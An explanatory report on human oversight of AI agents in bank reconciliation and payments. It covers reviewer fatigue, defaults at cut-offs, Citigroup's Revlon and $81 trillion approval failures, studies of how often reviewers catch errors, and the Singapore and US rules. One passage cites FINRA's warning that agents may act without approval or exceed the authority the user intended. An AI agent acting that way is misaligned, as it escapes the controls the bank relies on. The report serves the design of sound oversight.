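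*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without such a limit, reviewers may keep up by reading less.

Approval logs can help show whether reviewers are still checking the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. Fast approvals are not necessarily a good sign, because if reviewers approve almost everything without looking, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the bank's policy allows.

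Fatigue may also affect decisions. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a large bank, who each handled about 46 loan restructuring requests a day. The officers rejected most requests, and were less likely to approve a similar request between 11:00 and 15:00 or after 17:00 than in the early morning. For a typical request, the approval rate fell by up to 4.2 percentage points from 36.3 percent. Baer and Schnall estimate that this cost the bank $509,023 in one month.

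The shift is modest, and approvals recovered in the middle of the afternoon, so reviewers do not get steadily worse through the day. But if tired people tend to choose the easiest option, the design of the approval screen matters, because the easiest option for a reviewer with a long queue is usually to accept what the agent has proposed.

### Cases nobody has reviewed by the cut-off

Adding reviewers cannot resolve every case, because some outcomes arrive after the deadline. In the merchant benchmark, the program that waited for a definite status lost an average of $245 on each of these cases. A bank therefore has to decide in advance what its software will do if the outcome is still unknown at the deadline.

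*SARC* requires the software to refuse an action if nobody approves it in time. In its example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the software rejects it if nobody answers. If the software approved unanswered requests instead, humans would lose control whenever the reviewers were too busy to respond.

Refusing by default works for an agent's proposal to close a break, since the break stays open. It works less well for a correction to an instruction the bank has already sent, because if nobody approves a corrected share price, the trade may still settle at the wrong price. The default should depend on what will happen if nobody acts.

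| Unreviewed at the cut-off | Suggested default | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to close a break | Leave the break open | Someone must return to it the next day |
| New payment | Hold the payment | Possible fees, interest and a late delivery |
| Correction to an instruction already sent | Alert a duty manager before the cut-off, while someone can still stop the instruction | The manager's time, and a possible settlement failure |
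| Credit that the agent could not verify | Keep it marked as unverified and check again when the source reports | The bank cannot rely on the money yet |

The bank can compare the costs of holding and releasing a payment. If a day's delay costs $200 and sending the money to the wrong account would cost $100,000, holding is cheaper whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.2 percent. Few banks will know that chance precisely, but an unexplained change of account details could easily push it above 0.2 percent.

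US institutions are supposed to affirm share trades by 21:00 Eastern Time on the trade date. According to DTCC's *Answering Key Trade Affirmation Questions for T+1*, a trade that misses this cut-off can still settle if the delivering firm sends a separate order by 23:30 or on the next day. IHS Markit says this route costs the deliverer three times the normal amount and the receiver twice. That may be a reasonable price for a proper review of one doubtful trade, but it would be expensive as a routine. DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) reports about 3.02 million confirmations a day, so delaying 0.1 percent of them would affect some 3,000 trades.

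A bank also cannot leave every break open indefinitely. T2S, a shared European settlement platform, cancels unmatched instructions open for more than 20 business days, according to LuxCSD's *T2S*. An open break therefore needs an owner and a date for the next review.

When the agent should hand over its unfinished cases depends on the length of the reviewers' queue. With 54 cases waiting, nine reviewers need half an hour to reach the next one. A case that joins the end of this queue at 15:35 would be finished at about 16:10, so a fixed handover half an hour before a 16:00 cut-off would be too late. Code can calculate the handover time from the queue and move cases with an earlier cut-off or a larger possible loss to the front.

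When a proposal expires before anyone reviews it, the bank should record the case as unreviewed, even if the software has rejected the proposal. Panayotov would base the agent's autonomy on its acceptance rates, which expired proposals would otherwise distort. If the bank counted them as rejections, the agent would look worse than it is. If it counted them as acceptances, it might give the agent more autonomy because reviewers had run out of time.

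## Citigroup's payment errors: what human approvers miss

Extra reviewers help a bank meet a cut-off, but they protect it from errors only if they notice them. In August 2020, Citigroup's subsidiary Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them roughly $900 million after three people approved the transaction. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and two people missed the mistake.

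AI played no part in either error. The cases matter for agents because BNY, Anthropic and JUXT all rely on the same safeguard, a person who looks at prepared work and accepts or rejects it.

### The Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon owed them interest up to the day of the exchange and decided, for convenience, to pay interest to the other lenders too. The remaining principal, about $894 million, was not due for another three years.

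In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

Flexcube sent payments to outside parties unless staff changed the settings. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labeled principal, front and fund. They entered it only in the principal field, so the principal went to the lenders along with the interest.

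Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to handle the transaction before the money moved:

1. The maker, who worked for the contractor Wipro, entered the payment.
2. The checker, a Wipro team manager, reviewed it.
3. The approver, a Citibank senior manager, gave the final approval.

Furman found that all three believed setting the principal field was enough. Flexcube warned them that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount. They expected interest to go out, so the warning looked normal.

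Citibank discovered the transfer the next day and asked for the principal back. Even with $894 million missing, the approver at first blamed a fault in Flexcube rather than the settings.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. They had a strong motive, because Revlon appeared to be insolvent and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it, under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who are repaid by mistake. The appeals court overturned his judgment in September 2022. It held that the rule did not apply, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

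The court then refused the lenders a wider review, according to American Banker's *Citi's $500 million win holds, with Revlon lenders denied review*. Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022) reports that Citigroup reached an agreement with all ten remaining lenders that December. The last of them agreed to return their share, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*. Citigroup had found the mistake within a day, but by then it had spent more than two years in litigation.

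### $81 trillion instead of $280

The 2024 error began with four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, report that a sanctions screen blocked the payments in mid-March. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not.

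A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error and approved the payment for processing the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the payment 90 minutes after it posted. Citigroup reversed it several hours later.

No money left the bank. Citigroup told the reporters that its controls had found the error promptly and would have stopped any outgoing payment. But they found it only after the entry had reached the ledger, and the approval meant to keep it out had failed. An internal report listed 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 the year before. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no public figures on how often approvers at other banks let such errors through.

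Ordinary code could have stopped the $81 trillion entry. The amount was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets, so even a very high limit would have blocked it. A program could also have compared the entry with the four original payments, which were still in the system.

### Why three approvals can amount to one

If three approvers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. Citibank's approvers had different ranks and worked for two companies, but they shared the same mistaken belief about how Flexcube worked, so the third approval added little to the first.

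A few shared misunderstandings can undo most of the benefit of extra approvers. Suppose that all approvers miss the same 5 percent of errors because they share a mistaken belief, and that each independently misses 10 percent of the rest.

| Number of approvers | Errors missed if all misses are independent | Errors missed with the shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
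| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

After the second approver, the bank gains almost nothing by adding people who know the same things.

Approvers who use the same screen can also miss the same error, for example if the screen shows the settings but not the amount about to leave the bank. The employee who caught the $81 trillion error was looking at account balances, where its effect was obvious.

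People may also trust whoever handled the case before them. Furman found that the checker emailed the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The approver replied that it looked good and repeated that the principal was going there. An agent's explanation could influence an analyst in the same way, particularly if it is well written and most of the agent's earlier explanations were right.

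Some evidence indicates that people treat an AI's decisions differently from a colleague's. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed a deliberately incorrect grade. Researchers told some of them that the grade came from another teacher and others that it came from an AI. The teachers were less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought an AI had given it, but the supposed source made little difference when the grade was too lenient. One of the researchers suggests that people interpret an AI's strictness as competence. If bank analysts react the same way, they may be slow to question an agent that wrongly blocks a payment.

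### How many errors reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the large experiment closest to financial review. In it, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

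*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each person completed six programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

| What reviewers had to notice | Share caught |
|---|---|
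| Wrong digits in a company figure | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions supplied with the task | 31% |
| A hidden defect in code, all tasks | 39% (28 of 71) |
| A hidden defect in code that adds up a member's charges and refunds | 75% |
| A hidden defect in the hardest coding task | 8% |

The online workers were not accountants, and the programmers were mostly of intermediate skill. Bank analysts know their records better and should do better on some of these errors. Among the programmers, the catch rate rose from 17 percent for beginners to 57 percent for the most advanced. In a field study of accountants by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, experienced staff were more likely to step in when the AI reported low confidence. Less experienced staff sometimes accepted its answer anyway, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting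 Live up to the Hype?*

The experiments were also easier than bank work in one respect, because more than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues used to measure performance were wrong. A bank analyst may approve a hundred correct proposals before seeing a bad one, and staying alert for that long is hard.

Reviewers were best at catching wrong digits, which a fixed check can often find, and worst at catching figures that broke a rule. The best agents in the APEX-Accounting tests mostly failed on reasoning rather than arithmetic, so human reviewers may be worst at catching the errors that agents are most likely to make.

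The programmers reviewing the work were also usually confident when they had missed a hidden defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference is only weak evidence that very fast approvals indicate missed errors.

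Goldman's Argenti sees such weaknesses as a reason to add AI. When American Banker asked him whether computers are easier to fool than people, he replied that "humans are very easy to fool", especially when tired, and that criminals usually trick a company by tricking its staff. He wants AI to point out what a person may have overlooked.

That is a fair answer about fraud, but tiredness does not explain the Revlon payment well. A rested team with the same belief about the wash account would probably have approved it too. Pairing a person with an AI helps only when each can find errors the other misses.

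Human involvement does not necessarily make results worse. In a field experiment with a European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving bankers the final say over AI-produced investment advice did not lower its quality. The experiment does not show how many errors those bankers would have caught.

### When review pays for itself

A bank can estimate the value of reviewing a case with a simple rule. Review pays when

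error rate × share of errors caught × average loss per error > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $15, reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, and an error they miss costs $5,000. If the agent is wrong in 1 percent of cases, each review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30, which is more than the review costs. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, each review prevents an average loss of only $3, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 0.5 percent.

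The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the error rate. If the agent's errors resemble the wrong digits in Beck and colleagues' experiment and reviewers catch 82 percent of them, review prevents an average loss of $41 per case at the 1 percent error rate. If the errors break a rule and reviewers catch 31 percent, review prevents an average loss of $15.50 per case, barely more than it costs.

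The rule also applies to a second reviewer, who can catch only what the first one missed. At the 1 percent error rate, 0.4 percent of cases are still wrong after the first review. A second reviewer who independently catches 60 percent of those prevents an average loss of $12 per case, which is less than the $15 cost of the review. If both reviewers misunderstand the same things, the second review prevents even less. But with a possible loss of $100,000 per case, an independent second review prevents an average loss of $240.

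The possibility of a rare, very large loss can make review worth its cost even when errors are uncommon. Suppose that one error in 10,000 costs $500 million, about the sum that Revlon's lenders refused to return, and every other error costs $5,000. The average loss per error is then about $55,000. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, review appears to prevent an average loss of $33 per case, which is more than its $15 cost.

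At that error rate, review breaks even if one error in 25,000, or one case in 25 million, costs $500 million. A bank handling 3,000 cases each working day would see such an error about every 33 years. It could not estimate the frequency from its own history, and a few years without one would be almost no evidence of how rare these errors are.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch 60 percent of the enormous errors, but all three people missed the Revlon error, and the first two missed the $81 trillion error. If reviewers catch none of the largest errors, review is again worth only $3 per case, however large those errors are. The possibility of a huge loss is therefore a reason to pay for a check that would catch the error, and ordinary approval may not catch it.

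### How much evidence a bank needs before it stops reviewing

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) develops a similar rule for a reviewer who can choose how long to look. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed one takes ten hours. Checking is then worth the time when the error rate is above about 0.85 percent. A bank would have to check 352 cases in a row without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that its rate is lower.

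The same method requires about 600 clean cases for the 0.5 percent break-even rate above if the checks find every error, and about 1,000 if they find only 60 percent. The cases must be of the same kind, and a new model or product would restart the count.

A bank that is unsure of an agent's error rate should usually assume it is high. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who overestimates the agent's reliability tenfold can lose up to 33.5 minutes per case, including time lost later to missed errors, while one who underestimates it tenfold loses about seven minutes to unnecessary checking.

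Lijo tested how too much trust affects AI reviewers that check short briefs against company filings. When he told a reviewer that the model that drafted the briefs made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. Wrong figures got through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes earlier research by Dell'Acqua in which people also made less effort when they worked with a better AI. Improving an agent may therefore lower the share of its errors that reviewers catch, so a bank should measure that share again after an upgrade.

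### Showing the records first

An analyst who reads the agent's conclusion first may look only for evidence that supports it. For the $1,000 break in the shares, the screen could instead start with the booking, the confirmation and any amendment, and show the agent's conclusion only after the analyst has chosen a cause.

No study here tests exactly this order on bank records, but easy access to sources seems to help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on people who checked whether court files met the legal requirements for a judgment against an absent defendant. They were more accurate and 24 to 34 percent faster when they had AI findings linked to passages in the files. But the links have to be correct, and in FinBalance a model often cited the wrong documents.

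Making people think before they accept an answer has had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts for people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. Those who had to consider the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest errors but had the lowest overall accuracy after statistical adjustment. Those who had to consider "what if" questions accepted the most errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first opinion. A bank should probably reserve the records-first screen for cases that need judgment, and test it before relying on it.

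The screen should also make rejection as easy as approval. Beck and colleagues' participants who had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one flagged fewer errors than the others. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bank could let an analyst reject a proposal with one click and work out the correction afterwards.

The most useful thing to record about a payment is often its expected result. If Flexcube's warning had shown that about $900 million was going to outside lenders, Citibank's staff could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the three fields.

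### Recalculating from a separate source

Of the possible remedies, independent recalculation best fits both Citigroup errors. Revlon had sent Citibank the money for the interest before the transaction. A program could have compared that amount with the outgoing total and stopped the payment, which was more than 100 times too large. This comparison would not have depended on how the wash account worked, so the program could not have repeated the approvers' mistake.

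In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar principle for trading agents. Nobody should sign off a stage of the work without evidence from outside the agent's control. In their invented example, the agent's records show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, and only comparing the two reveals the difference.

Recalculation is easy once a program can get the figures, but it requires a known relationship between them. For example, interest received should equal interest paid, but no formula can show which price is right in the $1,000 break.

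### Planting test errors

A bank can add deliberately wrong proposals to the review queue and count how many its analysts reject. This measures the share of errors they catch, which is an input to the value-of-review rule and can't be calculated from ordinary approval records. If analysts review 400 proposals a day and four of them are planted, the bank has 100 results in five weeks. If analysts caught 60 percent, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. At $15 each, the extra reviews cost $60 a day.

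The planted errors should include correct figures used under the wrong rule, because a test that used only wrong digits would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The software must also block every planted proposal from posting, even when an analyst approves it.

Test errors seem less useful for keeping people alert. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures wrong for some participants and right for others, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. In the coding study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The counts are small, but any extra care seems to wear off quickly.

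The effect of feedback may last longer. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28 to 51 percent. The study had no comparison group, so some of that gain could have come from practice. It would still be sensible for a bank to show analysts the planted errors they missed, along with the record that would have revealed each one.

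### Stricter approval for larger amounts

Citibank already required three people, including a senior manager, to approve the Revlon transaction. Banks commonly require more senior approval for larger payments, and the value-of-review rule supports spending more on review where the possible loss is larger. In this case, though, requiring more senior approval would have added another person looking at the same settings.

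The threshold should apply to the amount the software is about to send, not the amount staff intend to send. Citibank's staff thought they were releasing $7.8 million, so a rule based on that figure would have treated the payment as a hundredth of its real size.

For payments above the threshold, the bank could require a separate calculation instead of another signature. One person would approve the transaction on screen while another works out the expected payment from the client's instruction, without seeing the first person's figures. If 30 of 3,000 daily payments exceed the threshold and each calculation takes 20 minutes, the calculations would take ten hours of work a day. Doing the same for all 3,000 would take 1,000 hours.

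## Singapore and the United States: what bank regulators ask

A bank decides how to divide the checking of an agent's work between code, reviewers and independent recalculation, but its supervisors can ask it to justify its choice. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that cover all AI, including agents. Six months earlier, the US Federal Reserve had replaced its main guidance on model risk with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI.

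Older laws on accounts and internal controls still apply to a US bank's agent. The two countries' requirements for an agent that only proposes ledger corrections are more alike than their different approaches suggest.

### The Singapore guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, including generative models and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS mainly expects institutions to make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from development to retirement, control the risks of AI from suppliers, and do all this in proportion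 to the risk.

MAS guidelines are not law, and a bank that departs from them commits no offence. However, MAS can consider a bank's compliance when it assesses how risky the bank is. In *From principles to practice*, an analysis of the draft, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls the recommendations non-binding but thinks MAS has become more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, which cover oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They should meet Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls over the AI life cycle and the skills and technology a bank needs, by 7 October 2028.

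The draft placed testing, human oversight and auditability among the life-cycle controls. If the final text keeps that arrangement, a bank needs to list and risk-rate its reconciliation agent by October 2027 but has another year to meet the expectations on testing and supervising it. Waiting the full year would be unwise, because a risk rating without test results is mostly guesswork. The October 2027 deadline also falls four days before Europe moves to next-day settlement, so banks active in both places will need the same operations staff for two projects at once.

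Tan reports that MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agentic AI would be useful.

### Rating an agent that corrects the ledger

Suppose a bank has an agent that investigates breaks and drafts correcting entries. For the $1,000 break in the shares, it finds that the price was amended to $50.10 and drafts an entry that raises the recorded cost from $500,000 to $501,000. An analyst approves the entry, and ordinary software posts it. The agent runs on an outside developer's model and drafts 30 corrections a day.

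Under the draft guidelines, the bank would rate this use of AI on factors including impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the harm a failure could do to the bank, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, the data and how the bank applies them. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the agent has and how closely people oversee it.

The bank should rate the agent's impact by what it could do over a day or a month. One wrong $1,000 entry has negligible impact, but a misunderstanding about one price feed could affect every correction that depends on it. Complexity is fairly high because the agent reads free text and may reach different conclusions on different runs.

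Reliance is the hardest to rate accurately. The analyst formally decides every case, which suggests a low rating, but reviewers can miss many errors. The bank should therefore base this rating on the measured share of errors that reviewers catch, which is much stronger evidence than an organisation chart that includes a reviewer.

The rating also has to change when the agent's permissions change. If the bank stops requiring an analyst to confirm corrections under $250, it relies on the agent much more, even though the model, its instructions and its accuracy stay the same. A rating of the model alone would not reflect this, so the bank needs to rate each use separately and review it again whenever it sets a new tolerance.

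If listing and rating each use of AI takes six hours, a bank with 300 uses would need 1,800 hours, or about one employee's working year, before it tested anything. Proportionality reduces this work for firms that make little use of AI. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft allows a firm to adopt only basic policies if AI is not an integrated part of its business processes. A bank whose agent drafts ledger entries every day would probably not qualify.

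### Oversight, replication and suppliers

Hogan Lovells explains that the draft requires more than having a person in the process. The people who monitor an AI system should have the ability and authority to do so, and the bank should design the system to make their work easier. The bank should also review these controls regularly.

An analyst overseeing the correcting agent has authority if they can reject an entry or stop the agent without first persuading the team that built it. Ability includes knowing how the ledger handles an amended trade. Good design might mean a screen that shows the booking, the confirmation and the balance that would result from the entry. Citibank's approvers on the Revlon payment had authority and rank, but their screen did not show the amount about to leave the bank. A bank could require three approvals and still not meet this expectation.

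Under the draft, banks should also document an AI system well enough for an independent reviewer or auditor to understand it and potentially replicate its results. That is straightforward for a fixed check but harder for a language model, which may produce a different explanation for the same break on a second run.

A bank can work around part of this problem by keeping a record of the information the agent used and the entry it proposed. A reviewer can then judge whether the evidence supported the entry without rerunning the agent.

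CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, even when a third party developed or operates it. The draft guidelines expected banks to consider how open a supplier is about the way it handles important risks.

This could be difficult, since few firms in the Bank of England's survey said they understood the AI they buy in any depth. A bank can still test a model on its own past breaks and withhold permission to post entries, even though it cannot inspect how an outside developer trained the model. It should also require notice before the supplier changes the model, because results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

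In March 2026 MAS announced a practical toolkit to supplement the guidelines, produced through Project MindForge, a joint project with the industry. A group of 24 banks, insurers, capital-market firms and other partners developed the toolkit, which covers agentic AI (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). Its handbook has 17 recommendations, each with specific practices. A supplement has case studies of what institutions learned from their own projects (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*).

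MAS also plans a working group with members of the MindForge consortium. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the group will develop frameworks for newer risks, including those posed by AI agents.

### Authorising each action as it happens

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* is a white paper that MAS published with financial institutions and technology firms on 3 July 2026. It addresses decisions made at runtime, that is, while the software is working, such as whether an agent should post a particular entry. A risk rating cannot settle those decisions, because it describes the agent in general and a bank may revise it once a year.

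The framework covers how a bank authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins, and what the bank records for each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. Fintech News Singapore explains that all three steps come before the action takes effect. The framework is meant more for agents that can act on their own, such as by starting payments or submitting trading orders, than for agents that only make recommendations to people.

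The order matters because agents can work faster than people can intervene. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* raises the same concern. If an agent posts 200 entries in ten minutes, an analyst who spends two minutes on each will take six hours and 40 minutes to read them. By then, other systems may have used the wrong balances, whereas a control that runs before posting can stop the first bad entry.

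The correcting agent is at the edge of the framework's scope. It only makes recommendations as long as an analyst confirms every entry, but it acts on its own once the bank lets it post entries below a certain amount. The table uses controls from earlier examples to show how a bank might handle the three matters for an agent that may post corrections of up to $250.

| Matter | Possible control for the correcting agent |
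|---|---|
| Authorisation | Ordinary code reads the amount and account from the bank's own records and compares them with what the agent may do |
| Human oversight | The case goes to an analyst if the amount exceeds $250, an amendment is in progress, a data source is late or the day's total has reached its limit |
| Record | The software stores the evidence, the proposed entry, the verdict with its policy version, and the name of anyone who approved it |

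Under this arrangement, the $1,000 correction would go to an analyst, but a $180 correction would go to one only if another condition applied. A small correction with a plausible but wrong cause could therefore still be posted without reaching an analyst, so the bank would also need to sample the posted entries later.

Banks do not have to adopt the framework. When asked in August whether it could become compulsory, MAS did not commit either way and gave no timetable, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS will keep developing good practices with the industry while it reviews its own expectations.

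### The gap in American model guidance

For about 15 years, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, shaped how US banks tested models. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks were supposed to have reviewers independent of the developers examine a model's design, monitor it in use, and compare its estimates with actual outcomes.

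That definition never suited a reconciliation agent well. A bank could have argued that an explanation such as "The counterparty confirmed an amended price" was not a quantitative estimate. A supervisor could have replied that the agent's output leads directly to a figure in the ledger.

SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, removes that argument by excluding generative and agentic AI from its scope. The exclusion does not exempt banks from controlling their agents, but it leaves the controls to each bank's own risk management and governance, without describing what adequate control would be.

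In a reconciliation department, SR 26-2 would probably cover a conventional statistical model that estimates how likely two records are to belong together. It does not cover a language-model agent that reads the same records, decides why they differ and drafts a correction, even though the agent does more and its errors are harder to predict. A bank that based its controls on the scope of the guidance would therefore examine the simpler tool more closely than the agent.

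US regulators have also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. Regulators use such requests to gather comments from banks and others without setting expectations, so this one can be at most an early step towards guidance.

Meanwhile, a bank can apply the older methods voluntarily. It can test the agent on the bank's archive of past breaks, which is the obvious equivalent of comparing estimates with outcomes. It can also have the agent examined independently, although the examiners would need to understand settlement as well as language models.

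### Duties that still apply to a US bank

The exclusion removed guidance but did not change the law. The law most relevant to reconciliation is probably the Securities Exchange Act, whose accounting provisions cover companies with registered securities, including the parents of the largest US banks. These companies must keep books that accurately reflect their transactions in reasonable detail. They must also have controls to ensure that they compare recorded assets with actual assets at reasonable intervals and act on any differences. This is in effect a legal duty to reconcile, and it applies whether a clerk or an AI agent does the work.

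The same provisions require controls to ensure that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". An analyst's approval of the $1,000 correction is a specific authorization, and a policy that lets software post corrections of up to $250 could be a general one. The law therefore does not appear to require a person to confirm every entry, but management must set the limits deliberately and the controls must enforce them.

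The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires management of a listed company to report each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must give an opinion too. The main concern is whether the controls could let a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, into the financial statements.

No single break of $1,000 comes close to being material at a large bank. However, auditors judge a weakness by the error it could reasonably allow, even if no such error has occurred. An agent with unrestricted power to post entries could therefore be a serious weakness even after a year without mistakes. Restricting it to small corrections and capping their total would make a material error much less likely.

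A bank also needs evidence that its human reviews are effective. In 2013 the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, warned them that a sign-off alone is little proof of an effective review. An auditor should want to know what the analyst compared, what would have led to a rejection, and whether the analyst followed up anything unusual, none of which a log of 7,500 clicks on "approve" would show.

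Even a careful audit sample has limited power. If an auditor examines 60 of the agent's approved corrections and finds that analysts reviewed all of them properly, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. At 30 corrections a day for 250 working days, a 5 percent failure rate would mean 375 corrections a year without a proper review.

In separate guidance on suppliers, issued in 2023, the US banking regulators confirmed that a bank remains responsible for work it gives to a third party, and described how to select, monitor and replace suppliers. For the correcting agent, the bank should know what the developer does with its records, how it will learn of a model change, and how staff would clear the day's breaks if the service failed an hour before the cut-off. Clearing the breaks without the agent could require more people than the bank still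 employs for the work.

### FINRA and agents at broker-dealers

Many US banks own broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, supervises these firms and has addressed agents more directly than SR 26-2 does. In 2024 it reminded firms that its rules apply regardless of the technology they use, so the duty to supervise a business also covers work done with generative AI.

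FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, discusses AI agents separately and warns that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and follow a chain of steps that is hard to audit. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to keep a person in the process, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do.

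These are suggestions, and the firm sets its own thresholds. But broker-dealers already have a duty to supervise, so one that gave its agent no limits would struggle to defend its supervision after an error.

FINRA also requires people who approve reconciliations and certain other back-office work to register as operations professionals, normally after an examination. A firm cannot avoid this requirement by having an agent approve the work instead. Singapore similarly proposes that overseers should be capable, but would let each bank decide what qualifications they need.

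The SEC's record-keeping rules for broker-dealers are more specific than anything in the guidance on AI. One permitted method of electronic storage keeps a time-stamped history of every change or deletion, including who made it, if a person did. Separate logins for agents, like those at BNY, would help a firm show whether an analyst or an agent changed a record.

### One agent under both regimes

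A bank that used the correcting agent in both Singapore and New York could use most of the same controls in each. The Singapore column below describes the draft guidelines where details of the final version may differ, and the US column covers a bank with a listed parent.

| | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the risk | List the agent and rate its impact, complexity and reliance | No such rating under SR 26-2, but the bank's own governance should cover the agent |
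| Testing | Test the agent in proportion to its rating | Have evidence that the controls over the ledger work |
| Approval | Give capable people the authority and tools to oversee the agent | Keep every entry within management's general or specific authorization |
| Records | Let an independent person understand and possibly replicate the results | Keep accurate books and evidence that the controls operated |
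| Supplier | The bank remains accountable | The bank remains responsible |
| Start | October 2027 and October 2028 | Already in force |

The largest difference is that Singapore's approach calls for testing the agent, while American financial-control law mainly calls for testing the process around it. If an agent got 5 percent of corrections wrong but analysts and fixed checks caught nearly all the errors, a US bank's controls could still be effective. A bank in Singapore would also have to consider whether an agent with that error rate was suitable for the job.

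Conversely, an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent might do well in Singapore's tests, yet a US auditor could object if analysts approved its entries without checking them. Neither test can replace the other, because a bank that measures only the agent learns nothing about its reviewers. If it measures only the final ledger, it may not notice that the agent has become worse until the reviewers are overwhelmed.

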